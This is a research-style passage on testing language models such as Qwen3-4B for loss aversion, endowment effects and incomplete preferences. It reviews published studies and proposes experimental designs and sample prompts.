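If an agent weights losses at least as heavily as gains (λ ≥ 1), its willingness to accept (WTA) can't be below its willingness to pay (WTP). Qwen3-4B's WTA is below its WTP, so to fit its prices, losses would have to count for less than gains, with a λ of about 0.81 if payments count as losses or 0.66 if they don't.

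Incomplete preferences combined with a rule of keeping the status quo can't produce the reversal either, because they put willingness to accept at the top of the range of values and willingness to pay at the bottom.

However, the reversal doesn't show that Qwen3-4B's preferences are complete. If the average object is worth anywhere from $5.17 to $7.89 to the model, and the model trades whenever it is undecided, it will sell for as little as $5.17 and pay up to $7.89, as observed. The prices rule out a general rule of keeping what it has when undecided, but they don't establish whether the model can rank the objects against money.

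An optimistic chooser, which goes by the highest figure in its range, could give the same prices, but it should also prefer unknown odds. Tak and colleagues offered their models a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn with an unknown mixture. Most of the models almost always chose the known urn, far more consistently than people do, so optimism could explain their prices only if it didn't extend to odds.

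### Could fairness explain it?

Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may have taught models to follow norms of fair pricing instead of looking after their own interests. An ordinary fair-price norm wouldn't be enough to create a gap between selling and buying prices. If a mug has one fair price, a model that always names it will give the same answer as a seller and as a buyer.

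Generosity toward the other party can produce a reversed gap only if the model also believes that the other party gains from the trade. Suppose the model values an object at $6.53, gives the other party's gain a third of the weight of its own, and assumes that someone who wants to buy the object values it at $9.25. If the model sells for $5.17, it loses $1.36 and the buyer gains $4.08. A third of the buyer's gain is $1.36, so $5.17 is the lowest price the model will accept. If it assumes that someone who wants to sell the object values it at only $3.81, the same reasoning makes $7.89 the highest price it will pay. But if it thought that everyone valued the object at $6.53, there would be no gap, as long as it gave the other party's gain less weight than its own.

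The published prices give this idea some support. Mentioning a willing buyer lowered the selling price from $5.17 to $4.13, as generosity would. Sadness also made the thinking models give away more money in a game where they could split a sum with another player. In Qwen3-4B, sadness widened the price gap from $2.72 to $2.99 when induced by a prompt and to $4.74 when induced by a vector.

Other figures fit less well. The lowest unsteered selling price came from the wording about getting rid of the item, which mentions no buyer. The sadness vector widened the gap almost entirely by raising the buying price. The disgust vector widened the gap most, to $6.02, although there's no obvious reason why disgust would make a seller generous.

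The reversed gap may simply come from the wording of the questions. The model is asked for a minimum price when it sells and a maximum when it buys. It might start from a typical shop price, then lower it for the minimum and raise it for the maximum. That would produce a reversed gap even if the model had no view about what the object is worth to its owner. Tak and colleagues kept the request for a minimum in all three selling prompts, so their comparison can't rule this out. The wording can't be the full explanation, since people who answer similar questions show the opposite gap, but people also have a habit of bargaining that a model may lack.

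Two changes to the prompts would help separate these explanations. The model could answer yes or no to one price at a time, which should shrink the gap if it comes from the wording. The other party could also be a machine that pays out at a random price and benefits nobody, which should shrink the gap if it comes from generosity.

Tak and colleagues asked for prices but didn't carry out any trades, so we don't know whether Qwen3-4B would trade at the prices it named, buying at $7.89 and selling at $5.17.

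### What bets show about loss aversion

Tak and colleagues measured λ separately, with coin tosses that the model could accept or refuse. Both the possible win and the possible loss ranged from $5 to $14 in steps of $1, which gives 100 different bets. They presented the bets in several wordings and fitted this curve to the answers:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁G + β₂L)))

Here G is the win and L is the loss. The ratio −β₂/β₁ estimates λ because it is the number of extra dollars of winnings needed to make up for one extra dollar of loss. The constant β₀ measures a general liking or dislike of betting.

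For the Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, λ was close to 1, which conflicts with both ordinary loss aversion and the idea that these models discount losses. An agent with a λ of 0.81 would accept an even chance of winning $9 or losing $11, which an agent with a λ of 1 would refuse.

Several models that answered without thinking gave unusable results. In some cases the fitted curve implied that a larger loss made the bet more attractive, which Tak and colleagues reasonably treat as a failure to understand the task. An estimate of λ is meaningful only if the model first passes simple checks, such as refusing the bet more often as the loss grows.

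A thinking model can work out the expected value of a coin toss and accept whenever it is positive, but it can't do this for a mug if the prompt doesn't give the mug's value. A λ near 1 therefore shows how the model handles bets with stated amounts of money, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would treat the loss of an object.

Malberg and colleagues appear to contradict this result. In their test for loss aversion, the average score across models was 0.33, and GPT-4o scored 0.62. But the test doesn't separate loss aversion from other reasons for making the same choice. The model chooses between a sure gain of some amount, a, and a coin toss that either wins k times that amount or loses a. The toss has an average payoff of (k − 1)a/2, which exceeds a only if k is above 3, but Malberg and colleagues only require k to be above 2 and describe the toss as more profitable on average. When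 k is between 2 and 3, a model that maximizes expected value will take the sure gain and be scored as loss averse. Even when k is above 3, ordinary caution about risk could lead to the same choice.

The benchmark also includes the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Economists often attribute it to reluctance to realize losses. GPT-4o scored −0.84, so it strongly preferred to sell the investment that had fallen. This is hard to reconcile with an aversion to realizing losses, although a model that repeats the standard advice to cut one's losses would also score this way.

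### Ownership wording in auctions

An auction can test whether words alone create a sense of ownership. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models bid against each other in groups of three. Each bidder received its own dollar value for the item. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. The best strategy under these rules is to bid exactly that value, so any other bid is an error. The four models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, all bid too little on average.

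The researchers tried 20 changes to the prompt. Some were based on prospect theory, including an endowment frame, which could in principle separate the two explanations. Suppose the item is worth $30 and the bidder comes to see it as its own. If λ is 1.5 and payments don't count as losses, losing the auction counts as a $45 loss, so the bidder should bid up to $45. A bidder with incomplete preferences has no reason to change its bid, because the prompt states the exact value and leaves no range to be undecided about.

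The endowment frame seemed at first to make bids less accurate, but the effect was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons (q = 0.10, against a threshold of 0.05). That comparison also used the absolute size of the error, which doesn't show whether bids rose or fell, and only higher bids would suggest loss aversion. Telling the models to be averse to risk raised the average error from $3.20 to $4.71, so wording could affect them.

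Even a clear null result would have been weak evidence about mugs, because an auction item with a stated dollar value resembles the vouchers that people traded without any endowment effect. Zhu and colleagues add that more capable models already bid close to the true value, so prompts of this kind can improve their bids only a little.

### Do larger models behave more like people?

Bini and colleagues found that larger models answered questions about preferences more like people did. The Wharton experiments fit this pattern, since GPT-3.5 showed a reversed endowment effect and GPT-4 apparently did not. The pattern would suggest that the reversal in *Sparks of Rationality* is specific to small models and will disappear as models get larger.

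Other results make that doubtful. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size or ability and the overall strength of its biases. Their loss-aversion scores for Llama models rise from 0.02 at 1 billion parameters to 0.41 at 70 billion, then fall to 0.27 at 405 billion. Thinking may also work against the trend. Tak and colleagues found that it made models more consistent and brought them closer to maximizing expected value, which is less like human behavior. It did not remove the reversed price gap.

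All of these studies relied mainly on older models, so it isn't safe to assume that either the human-like pattern or the reversed one holds for the models people now use as agents. The models that Bini and colleagues tested are several generations old, as are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and most of the models in the 2024 benchmark. Even the auction study, from September 2026, used four older models in its main experiments because they still made enough mistakes to study.

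### Which designs are missing

These studies cover some parts of the human experiments and leave out others that matter more for telling the two explanations apart.

| Design | Run by | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prices with and without the object | Tak and colleagues; Malberg and colleagues | Choosers, who own nothing and pick between the object and cash |
| Swaps between two objects | González Bonorino and colleagues, one example | The reverse swap, and a choice by a model that owns neither |
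| Moving the status quo label | Malberg and colleagues | A version with no label, and one where doing nothing keeps the status quo |
| λ from bets, alongside prices | Tak and colleagues | A check of whether λ and the price gap rise and fall together |
| A sweetener added to a close choice | None of these studies | The whole design |
| A reference point that the model can't keep | None of these studies | The whole design |

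The lack of a chooser condition is a serious gap because we can't tell whether Qwen3-4B undercharges as a seller, overpays as a buyer, or does both.

The lack of sweeteners matters even more when testing for incompleteness, because a price gap in either direction can't show whether a model is undecided. Tak and colleagues scored their models for completeness, but they counted an undecided answer and a choice that changes with the order of the options as the same kind of failure.

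They also came close to testing loss aversion directly. Adding a fear vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its λ in bets from about 1 to about 1.5, but they report prices under sadness and disgust, not under fear. If loss aversion affects how the model prices objects, the fear vector should also raise the ratio of WTA to WTP, from 0.66 to about 0.98 if payments don't count as losses, or to about 1.47 if they do. If the ratio stayed at 0.66 while λ rose, the model's prices would have little to do with how it weighs losses in bets.

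## Choices between two options when nothing is owned

Suppose an agent will pay no more than $2 for a mug and won't sell one for less than $5. To find out why, a researcher can remove ownership by telling the agent that it has neither a mug nor any money and offering it a choice between the two. The researcher makes 11 offers, raising the sum of money from $1 to $6 in 50-cent steps. The agent goes through the offers once with a forced choice and once with the option to answer that it can't decide. The researcher then repeats the offers with a sweetener, such as an extra 25 cents, added to either the mug or the money.

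### What each explanation predicts

A loss-averse agent gains something whichever option it takes, so λ drops out of the comparison. The agent switches from the mug to the money once, at $3.16 if payments count as losses and at $2 if they don't. In the first case, it takes the mug at every sum up to $3 and the money from $3.50 on. Either way, it has no reason to opt out unless the sum exactly equals the mug's value.

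An agent with incomplete preferences is undecided from $2 to $5, so it opts out of the seven offers, out of 11, in that range. At these sums it would neither sell a mug nor buy one. The no-trade range should therefore still be about $3 wide, even though the agent owns nothing. Under loss aversion, the width should shrink to zero.

Adding a sweetener of s dollars to the money raises an offer of p dollars to p + s, and adding it to the mug has the same effect as lowering the offer to p − s. An undecided agent stays undecided after either change if p is between 2 + s and 5 − s, or between $2.25 and $4.75 for a 25-cent sweetener. A loss-averse agent switches to the option it turned down if the sweetener on that option is larger than the gap between p and $3.16.

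| Offer | Loss aversion, mug worth $3.16 | Incomplete preferences, mug worth $2 to $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mug or $1.50 | Mug | Mug |
| Mug or $3 | Mug | Undecided |
| Mug or $3.25 | Money | Undecided |
| Mug plus 25 cents, or $3.25 | Mug | Undecided |
| Mug or $4.50 | Money | Undecided |
| Mug or $5.50 | Money | Money |

A researcher can measure the width of the range by increasing the sweetener until it settles the choice. At the midpoint, $3.50, this would take more than $1.50 added to one option.

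The test can also separate the two causes when both are present. For an agent that counts payments as losses, the selling price divided by the buying price gives only the product γλ², where γ is the mug's highest value divided by its lowest. When the agent owns nothing, it opts out at exactly the amounts between those two values, so the highest of these amounts divided by the lowest gives γ. If the agent with prices of $2 and $5 opts out from $2.40 to $4.17, then γ is 4.17/2.40, or 1.74. Since γλ² is 5/2, or 2.5, λ² is 2.5/1.74, or 1.44, and λ is 1.2.

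The same list, with higher sums, would help explain the reversed gap that Tak and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, which sold at $5.17 and bought at $7.89. If the model gives losses less weight than gains and counts payments as losses, it should switch once, at about $6.39. If it can't rank the objects against money and trades whenever it is undecided, it should opt out between $5.17 and $7.89.

### Choosers in the mug experiments

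The choosers in Kahneman and colleagues' mug experiment worked through a similar list, but without an opt-out. Their valuations were close to the buyers' and far below the sellers', which fits loss aversion. But people who couldn't rank a mug against sums between about $3 and $7 would have given the same answers if they had taken the money whenever they were unsure. The result does count against undecided choosers having picked at random, since random picking would have led them to take the mug about half the time at $4 or $5.

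Franciosi, Kujal and colleagues (1994), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, suspected that the words "buy" and "sell" prompt people to bargain. They removed both words and "price", and asked all three groups to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. On average, owners wanted $5.36, choosers wanted $3.88, and the group that had to give up money would give up $2.19. In the earlier experiments the averages were $6.89, $3.05 and $1.91, so the gap between owners and choosers fell from $3.84 to $1.48. The new participants came from a different university, which may explain part of the change. Even so, anyone who compares a model's choices as an owner and as a chooser should word the two tasks alike.

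### Experiments with an opt-out

Nielsen and Rigotti let people report indifference and not knowing as separate answers. Participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers used the answers to predict which gamble each participant would prefer in a question the participant never saw, and paid them accordingly. The researchers left "don't know" answers out of the prediction, so participants had a reason to give that answer when it was true.

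39% of participants gave this answer at least once, but it made up only about 3% of all answers. A mug and a sum of money may be harder to compare than two gambles that both pay in dollars. Nielsen and Rigotti found some support for this, since the gambles that people couldn't rank tended to differ more in their payoffs than those they ranked as equal.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used real goods. They showed students all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". Winners who had deferred on a menu lost £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other if the computer later picked that menu for payment. Despite the cost, 35% of the second group deferred at least once, and those who did deferred on about 12 menus on average.

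They also describe an experiment by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer that resembles the mug list. People chose between a lottery and a rising series of guaranteed amounts, and marked each choice "sure" or "unsure". Their payment depended only on their best estimate of the switching point, so they had no financial reason to report the width of the unsure range accurately. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a similar design that lets people defer and also compares choices framed as gains with those framed as losses.

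Danan and Ziegelmeyer used a sweetener to rule out indifference. People could earn a small bonus by committing now to a sure sum or to a lottery with two equally likely prizes, or they could postpone the choice to another session a week later. An indifferent person would take the bonus, so people who postpone strictly prefer to wait (Danan 2005, *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*). The first version of the study, *Are preferences incomplete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer 2004), found incompleteness in two-thirds of the people whose choices fitted the theory. A later version, *Are preferences complete?* (2006), also reports significant incompleteness.

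Postponing the choice wouldn't work as well for a language model. A person may think about it for a week, but a model given the same prompt a week later computes the same probabilities, unless its developers have changed it.

People may also let chance decide a hard choice. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants made choices that don't fit standard models of complete preferences. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe the design, people could bet on known odds, bet on unknown odds, or let a random device decide. Half of those who repeatedly used the device would never pay even a small amount for it, which fits incomplete preferences. About a third would always pay, which suggests they liked randomizing for its own sake.

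Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that experiments with deferral allow too many other explanations, such as changing preferences, a liking for flexibility or a wish to learn more. They instead collected all their answers at one time. Participants bet on which of two shapes was larger and could mix the two bets. They also stated what chance of winning the prize they considered as good as each bet, and could give a range instead of a single number. Many of the answers didn't fit even very general models of complete preferences. However, participants were unsure about a fact, which shape was larger, so the result doesn't show that people find it hard to rank a mug against money.

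### Telling indifference from incomparability

Suppose an agent will take either a mug or $3. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok show in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006) how the agent's other choices can reveal whether it is indifferent between the two or can't rank them. If it is indifferent, it must treat the mug and the $3 alike when comparing them with any third option. The sweetener test is a special case in which the third option is, say, $3.50, which is convenient because we know in advance that the agent prefers $3.50 to $3.

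Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual standard of consistency, an agent that picks one option and rejects another should never accept the rejected one while the first is available. An agent with a range of $2 to $5 breaks this rule. It accepts either the mug or $3 when offered only those two, but once $3.50 is added, it accepts the mug or the $3.50 and rejects the $3. Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom so that this pattern counts as consistent, but a researcher who scores a model's answers by the usual axiom would count it as an error.

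Mandler's *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* examines exchanges instead. An indifferent agent can swap two options back and forth without ending up worse off, so it never needs to refuse. An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money through a series of swaps between options it can't rank, as in the earlier example of $6, a mug and $4, so it must refuse some of them to avoid a loss.

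An agent that chooses both options may be indifferent between them or unable to rank them. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people select as many items as they liked from menus of gift cards. Anyone who selected everything on the menu that counted for payment received a random item from it, so people with a favorite had a reason not to select the rest. They selected both items on 16% of the two-item menus. Gerasimou treats this as indifference, which follows if preferences are complete, but some people might have selected both because they couldn't rank them. Adding a small sweetener to one item would distinguish indifference from an inability to rank.

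### Gerasimou's account of deferral

Predicting the same range with and without ownership requires a theory of what undecided agents do in both situations. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* (Gerasimou, 2015) derives both behaviors from a single fixed, incomplete ranking. Someone who has no insurance and can't rank the policies on offer stays uninsured for now, even if they would buy any one of them if it were the only one available. Someone who already has one of the policies keeps it unless another ranks higher. Likewise, an agent that can't rank a mug against $3.50 opts out when it has neither and keeps whichever one it already has.

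When an agent that has nothing chooses among more than two options, this model predicts that it picks an option that no other option beats and that beats at least one other. It opts out only if it can't rank any of the options against each other. Suppose we offer it a mug, $2.50 or $3. It can't rank the mug against either sum, but $3 beats $2.50, so it takes the $3. Adding the $2.50 option settles the choice between the mug and $3, even though raising the sum from $2.50 to $3 would not settle a choice between the mug and money alone. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect.

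Other rules for incomplete preferences give different answers. In another model by Gerasimou, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues fitted to their data, people choose an option only if it beats all the others. For most people who deferred, this model explained their choices better than ordinary utility maximization did.

| Rule | Mug or $3 | Mug, $2.50 or $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences, mug worth $3.16 | Mug | Mug |
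| Accept anything that no option beats | Either | Mug or $3 |
| Take what no option beats and what beats another | Opts out | $3 |
| Take only what beats all the others | Opts out | Opts out |

The three-option menu therefore separates all four rules, but other possible explanations weaken the evidence from a switch to $3. A model may have learned the attraction effect from marketing texts, or it may treat two sums of money as a sign that money is the expected answer.

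Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, warns against treating an opt-out as just another option. Suppose an agent prefers a mug to a pen but can't rank the mug against a chocolate bar, and it chooses an item only if it prefers that item to every other one offered. It takes the mug over the pen but opts out when offered the mug and the chocolate bar. Its ranking is the same both times, and it never compares the mug with having nothing. But if we count "neither" as an option, the agent seems to prefer the mug to "neither" in the first choice and "neither" to the mug in the second.

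### Uncertainty about what the mug is worth

An agent with complete preferences may defer because it doesn't know enough about the mug. Suppose it thinks the mug is equally likely to be worth $2 or $5 and expects to find out soon. If it must choose now, it switches from the mug to the money at $3.50, the mug's average value. If it is offered $3.50 and can wait, it will take the money if the mug turns out to be worth $2 and the mug if it turns out to be worth $5, for an average of $4.25. Waiting is worth 75 cents, so the agent will turn down a 25-cent bonus for committing now. It would do the same at any sum between $2.50 and $4.50. This behavior looks the same as incomparability, including the refusal of the bonus.

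This explanation depends on the agent expecting to learn something. Costa-Gomes and colleagues let people try the headsets before the final choice in one experiment but not in the other, and people deferred at similar rates, on an average of 3.8 and 4.8 menus. That suggests that people weren't deferring mainly to learn more, although deferral also cost less in the experiment without a trial. With a model, the researcher can rule out this motive by describing the mug fully and stating that the choice is final and no more information will follow.

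Uncertainty can still matter when there is nothing to learn. An agent that can't put definite odds on the mug being worth $5 may be unable to rank it against $3.50. This incompleteness is real, but it comes from the agent's beliefs about the mug, so it should shrink as the description improves. Nielsen and Rigotti tested this by telling some participants the exact odds. Of these, 37% gave the "don't know" answer at least once, compared with 39% in the original experiment, so most of the incompleteness seems to have come from people's tastes. But missing information can matter a great deal. In another experiment they hid some of the payoffs, and 36% of participants said they couldn't rank two gambles that differed only in a hidden amount.

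### What a forced chooser does

Incomplete preferences don't determine what an agent does when it has to choose. If the agent completes its preferences by caution or by averaging, it has a single switching point, and adding 25 cents to the mug raises that point by 25 cents, just as it would for an agent with complete preferences. So even when a forced list shows that an agent's choices are complete, its preferences may not be.

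An undecided agent might also pick at random, taking the mug about half the time at every sum from $2 to $5. Sweeteners would then change how often it takes the mug only near the ends of that range. *Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019) suggests that people's choices may vary because they are trying to complete their preferences. But noise can also produce a flat response curve, as "Telling preferences from sampling noise and wording effects" explains.

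The forced list is more useful when compared with the list that has an opt-out. If an agent has incomplete preferences, its forced choices should be less consistent, especially at the sums where it would have opted out. Nielsen and Rigotti found far more circular rankings when they forced people to choose, and indifference and incompleteness could explain about a third of them. Even when people had stated a definite preference, they made the opposite forced choice 14% of the time. These reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti take the reversals as signs of incompleteness that people hadn't noticed, but careless mistakes are probably also most common in close or difficult comparisons.

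Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that 57% of the people who had to choose made fully consistent choices, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Much of this difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices that can contradict each other. After the researchers subtracted the consistency expected from random choices, the figures were 57% and 61%. Among people who had to choose, 47% of those rated most indecisive by a personality questionnaire were fully consistent, compared with 70% of the most decisive. Among those who could defer, the indecisive were at least as consistent as the decisive.

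This test can therefore support incompleteness more strongly than it can rule it out. If a model opts out between about $2 and $5, still opts out when either option is sweetened, and chooses firmly outside that range, this is good evidence that its preferences are incomplete. If it switches once and never opts out, it may have complete preferences, or it may have incomplete preferences and a firm rule for completing them. The coin-toss gamble described earlier, in which the agent must hand over a mug on tails, can then help distinguish loss aversion from caution.

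### Prompts for a model

The following prompt adapts the four answers that Nielsen and Rigotti used:

> You have neither of the items below, and nobody has promised you either one.
>
> Option 1: a new white ceramic coffee mug that holds 350 ml.
>
> Option 2: $3.50 in cash.
>
> We will use your answer to predict which items you would choose in other cases. If you answer D, we will leave this question out. You will not get any more information about the items.
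>
> A. I rank option 1 above option 2.
>
> B. I rank option 2 above option 1.
>
> C. I rank the two options exactly the same.
>
> D. I don't know how I rank the two options.
>
> Reply with one letter.

The sentence about answer D removes any penalty for opting out. If opting out left the model with nothing, the model might choose one of the two options just to avoid that, even though it couldn't rank them.

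For the forced version, the researcher removes answers C and D and the sentence about D, and adds "If you are unsure, pick the answer that fits best." For the sweetened versions, option 1 becomes "the same mug and 25 cents in cash", or option 2 becomes "$3.75 in cash". Each offer should go into a new conversation, because a model's earlier answers may make its later ones more consistent with them. The researcher should also randomize the order of the options and of the answers.

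A few more questions, in the same format, check whether the model uses the four answers as intended:

- **The mug or an identical mug.** The right answer is C. When Nielsen and Rigotti offered people the same gamble twice, 93% called the two equal and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.
- **The mug, or the same mug and 25 cents.** The model should prefer the second option. If it doesn't, the sweetener isn't an improvement in its eyes, and the sweetened offers can't show anything.
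- **A voucher that pays $3.50, or a sum of cash.** The model should switch once, at $3.50. If it opts out over a wide range here, its opt-outs for the mug aren't evidence of incomparability.
- **The mug or nothing.** The model should take the mug. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people who had deferred when offered a single headset, because their other deferrals might not have reflected indecision either.
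- **Two sums of cash, both hidden.** Many people answer D to questions like this. If a model never does, the absence of D from its answers about the mug says little about whether its preferences are complete.

A model may also fail these checks by answering D to nearly everything, including the voucher and the mug with 25 cents. Its developers may have trained it to deny having preferences. "When models are trained to say they have no preferences" covers this problem.

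## Moving the reference point between two options that are not owned

Another test also offers the agent two options that it doesn't own. The researcher changes only the description of the position that the agent is about to lose. If the agent is loss averse, the lost position can still serve as its reference point, so a new description can reverse its choice. If the agent has fixed but incomplete preferences and a habit of keeping what it has, the description should make no difference, because neither option lets it do that.

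### The job problem

In a problem of this kind from *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991), participants imagined that their professional training had included an assigned part-time job. The training was ending, and they had to choose between two new jobs that differed from the old one mainly in social contact and commuting time. The problem had two versions, with the same new jobs but different training jobs.

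| Job | Contact with others | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Training job, version 1 | Isolated for long stretches | 10 minutes |
| Training job, version 2 | Much pleasant interaction | 80 minutes |
| New job A | Limited | 20 minutes |
| New job B | Moderately sociable | 60 minutes |

In version 1, 70% of participants chose job A. In version 2, only 33% did.

Loss aversion predicts this shift. Compared with the first training job, both new jobs have a longer commute and more company. The 40-minute difference between their commutes is therefore a difference between two losses, and it counts for more than the same difference between two gains would. This favors job A. Compared with the second training job, both new jobs have a shorter commute and less company. The difference in company is now the one between two losses, so it counts for more, which favors job B.

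The training job was assigned, so it doesn't show what the participant likes, and it is ending, so nobody can keep it. But reading about a 10-minute commute might make people think about commuting no matter whose commute it is, and neither version tests for this alternative explanation.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent's monthly leisure pass has expired, and the agent can have one of two new passes. Pass A covers 6 cinema visits and 2 museum visits, and pass B covers 2 cinema visits and 6 museum visits.

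The simplest loss-averse agent scores each new pass against the expired one, adding 1 for each extra visit and subtracting λ for each lost visit. Here λ is 2 for both kinds of visit.

| Expired pass | Score of pass A | Score of pass B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cinema, 1 museum | −2 + 1 = −1 | −10 + 5 = −5 | A |
| 1 cinema, 7 museum | 5 − 10 = −5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | B |
| 1 cinema, 1 museum | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Tie |

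In the first two rows, the pass that is more like the old one leads by 4(λ − 1) points. The lead is zero when λ is 1. When λ is below 1, the lead is negative and the agent chooses the pass that is *less* like the old one.

This is a way to investigate the reversed price gap in Qwen3-4B, whose selling prices for objects were lower than its buying prices. If the model gives losses less weight than gains, with a λ of 0.81, it should choose pass B after the cinema-heavy pass expires, because pass B scores 0.95 and pass A scores 0.19. If it can't rank the options and trades whenever it is undecided, the expired pass should not affect its choice.

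A strong preference for one pass can hide loss aversion. If pass B came with a bonus worth 5 points, such as free snacks, the agent would choose it whichever old pass it had, because the reference point shifts the comparison by only 4 points. The researcher should therefore start with two options that the model chooses about equally often when the prompt mentions no old pass.

The test can also measure λ if the researcher varies the number of museum visits on pass B. Suppose that after the cinema-heavy pass, the agent chooses pass B only if it covers more than 10 museum visits, while after the museum-heavy pass, anything above 4 is enough. Pass B has four fewer cinema visits than pass A, so eight extra museum visits make up for them in the first case and two in the second. The ratio of these numbers is 4, and λ is its square root, 2. We take the square root because loss aversion raises the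 value of cinema visits in the first case and of museum visits in the second. If λ differed between the two kinds of visit, this method would give the geometric mean of the two values.

These switching points assume that only gains and losses count. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) describes a common version of loss aversion in which each option also has an intrinsic utility that doesn't depend on the reference point. If each visit had an intrinsic utility of 1, a lost visit would count as 3 in total and a gained one as 2. The agent would switch at 8 and about 4.7 museum visits, and the method would give 1.5, the overall ratio of losses to gains.

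### Why the old position has to be gone

Masatlioglu and Ok distinguish three effects of a starting position. It can attract the agent to itself, make the agent look for something better, and change how the agent ranks the other options. Incomplete preferences combined with a tendency to keep the starting position can explain the first two. But neither of those effects can influence the agent's choice once it has lost its starting position, so any remaining effect must come from a change in how it ranks or chooses between the other options.

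Masatlioglu and Ok's models illustrate what can go wrong if the agent can keep its old position. In their main model, an agent without a status quo picks the option with the highest utility. An agent with a status quo first discards every alternative that isn't appealing relative to the status quo, then picks the highest-utility option from those left. If it discards nothing, it is an ordinary utility maximizer, and if it discards every alternative, it always keeps the status quo. In a stricter version, an alternative survives only if it is at least as good as the status quo on every criterion the agent cares about, which is essentially the unanimity rule for incomplete preferences.

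Suppose an agent of the stricter kind isn't sure how much a cinema visit is worth, but puts it somewhere between half a museum visit and two museum visits. When it has no status quo, it chooses the pass with more visits in total. We raise pass B to 7 museum visits, which gives it 9 visits in total against pass A's 8, so the agent would choose pass B if it had no status quo.

Now we give the agent a pass for 6 cinema visits and 1 museum visit, which it can keep. Pass A is better than this old pass under every comparison. Pass B is worse under at least one, because if a cinema visit is worth two museum visits, pass B is worth 11 museum visits and the old pass is worth 13. The agent therefore discards pass B and takes pass A. If its old pass had covered 1 cinema visit and 6 museum visits, it would have discarded pass A and taken pass B. Changing the old pass reverses the agent's choice even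 though its preferences are fixed and it has no loss aversion.

The table uses the original passes again, with 6 museum visits on pass B. It compares a loss-averse agent with λ = 2 to an agent that has the same incomplete preferences as before but can say when it is undecided.

| Old pass (cinema, museum) | Can keep it: loss aversion | Can keep it: incomplete | Expired: loss aversion | Expired: incomplete |
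|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1 | Keeps it | Keeps it | A | Undecided |
| 6, 1 | A | A | A | Undecided |
| 1, 1 | A and B tie | Undecided between A and B | A and B tie | Undecided |
| 1, 6 | B | B | B | Undecided |
| 1, 7 | Keeps it | Keeps it | B | Undecided |

The agents differ only in the middle row when they can keep the old pass, but in every row when it has expired. In the middle row, with the old pass still available, a sweetener would settle the loss-averse agent's choice but not the other agent's.

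Running both versions is useful. If a model keeps the 7–1 pass when it can, but the description of that pass doesn't affect its choice once the pass has expired, its behavior matches what incomplete preferences and a habit of keeping what it has would predict. This isn't conclusive, because a loss-averse agent would do the same if its reference point moved as soon as it learned that the pass had expired.

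Some evidence suggests that an option can keep influencing people after they lose it. In *Choosing to search*, Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay gave people a default option and let them search for a better one. People who reject a default may differ from those who keep it, so in one treatment the experimenters sometimes forced participants to give it up. The default still affected what those participants chose. However, the effect the experimenters studied was that a good default makes people hold out for something better. This shows that a lost option can raise people's standards, but not that it changes how they trade one attribute against another.

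### Defaults that people don't choose

Masatlioglu and Uler (2013), in *Understanding the reference effect*, tested how a default affects the choice between other options when people don't choose the default itself. They identified properties that distinguish classes of reference-dependent models and tested them in a laboratory experiment. The results depended on whether one or both of the other options dominated the default, that is, were at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

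Masatlioglu and Uler found that the default affected choices when it was asymmetrically dominated, meaning that only one of the options dominated it. For example, only pass A dominates the 6–1 pass. They found no evidence of an effect when the default was symmetrically dominated, meaning that both options dominated it, as they do the 1–1 pass.

Masatlioglu and Ok propose the principle that a status quo which loses to every alternative shouldn't affect the choice among the alternatives. They also report that between 75% and 85% of participants satisfied this principle in each of three treatments in the experiment. The rest may simply have made mistakes. If people choose wrongly one time in ten, two choices that should match will differ 18% of the time.

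In our example, the simplest form of loss aversion produces the same contrast between the two kinds of default. When both options are better than the default in every respect, the agent counts only gains, and the default lowers both scores by the same amount. When only one option is better in every respect, the other involves a loss, to which the agent gives extra weight.

Loss aversion with diminishing sensitivity is harder to reconcile with the missing effect. Suppose the default covers 1 cinema visit and no museum visits, and each gain counts as its size raised to the power of 0.8. Pass A then scores 5.37 and pass B scores 5.19, so the default tips the choice toward pass A, but by so little that the effect would be easy to miss.

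Masatlioglu and Ok's main model allows the result but doesn't require it, because it doesn't specify which options a given status quo rules out. An agent with the 6–1 pass may or may not rule out pass B.

Masatlioglu and Uler conclude that some existing models are mostly consistent with their data but lack predictive power, and that none makes the specific predictions their results suggest. Masatlioglu and Ok add that the simplest form of loss aversion and the general form differed substantially in how well they explained the data. The general form includes the simple one as a special case, so it must have explained the data better, but any model fits better with more freedom.

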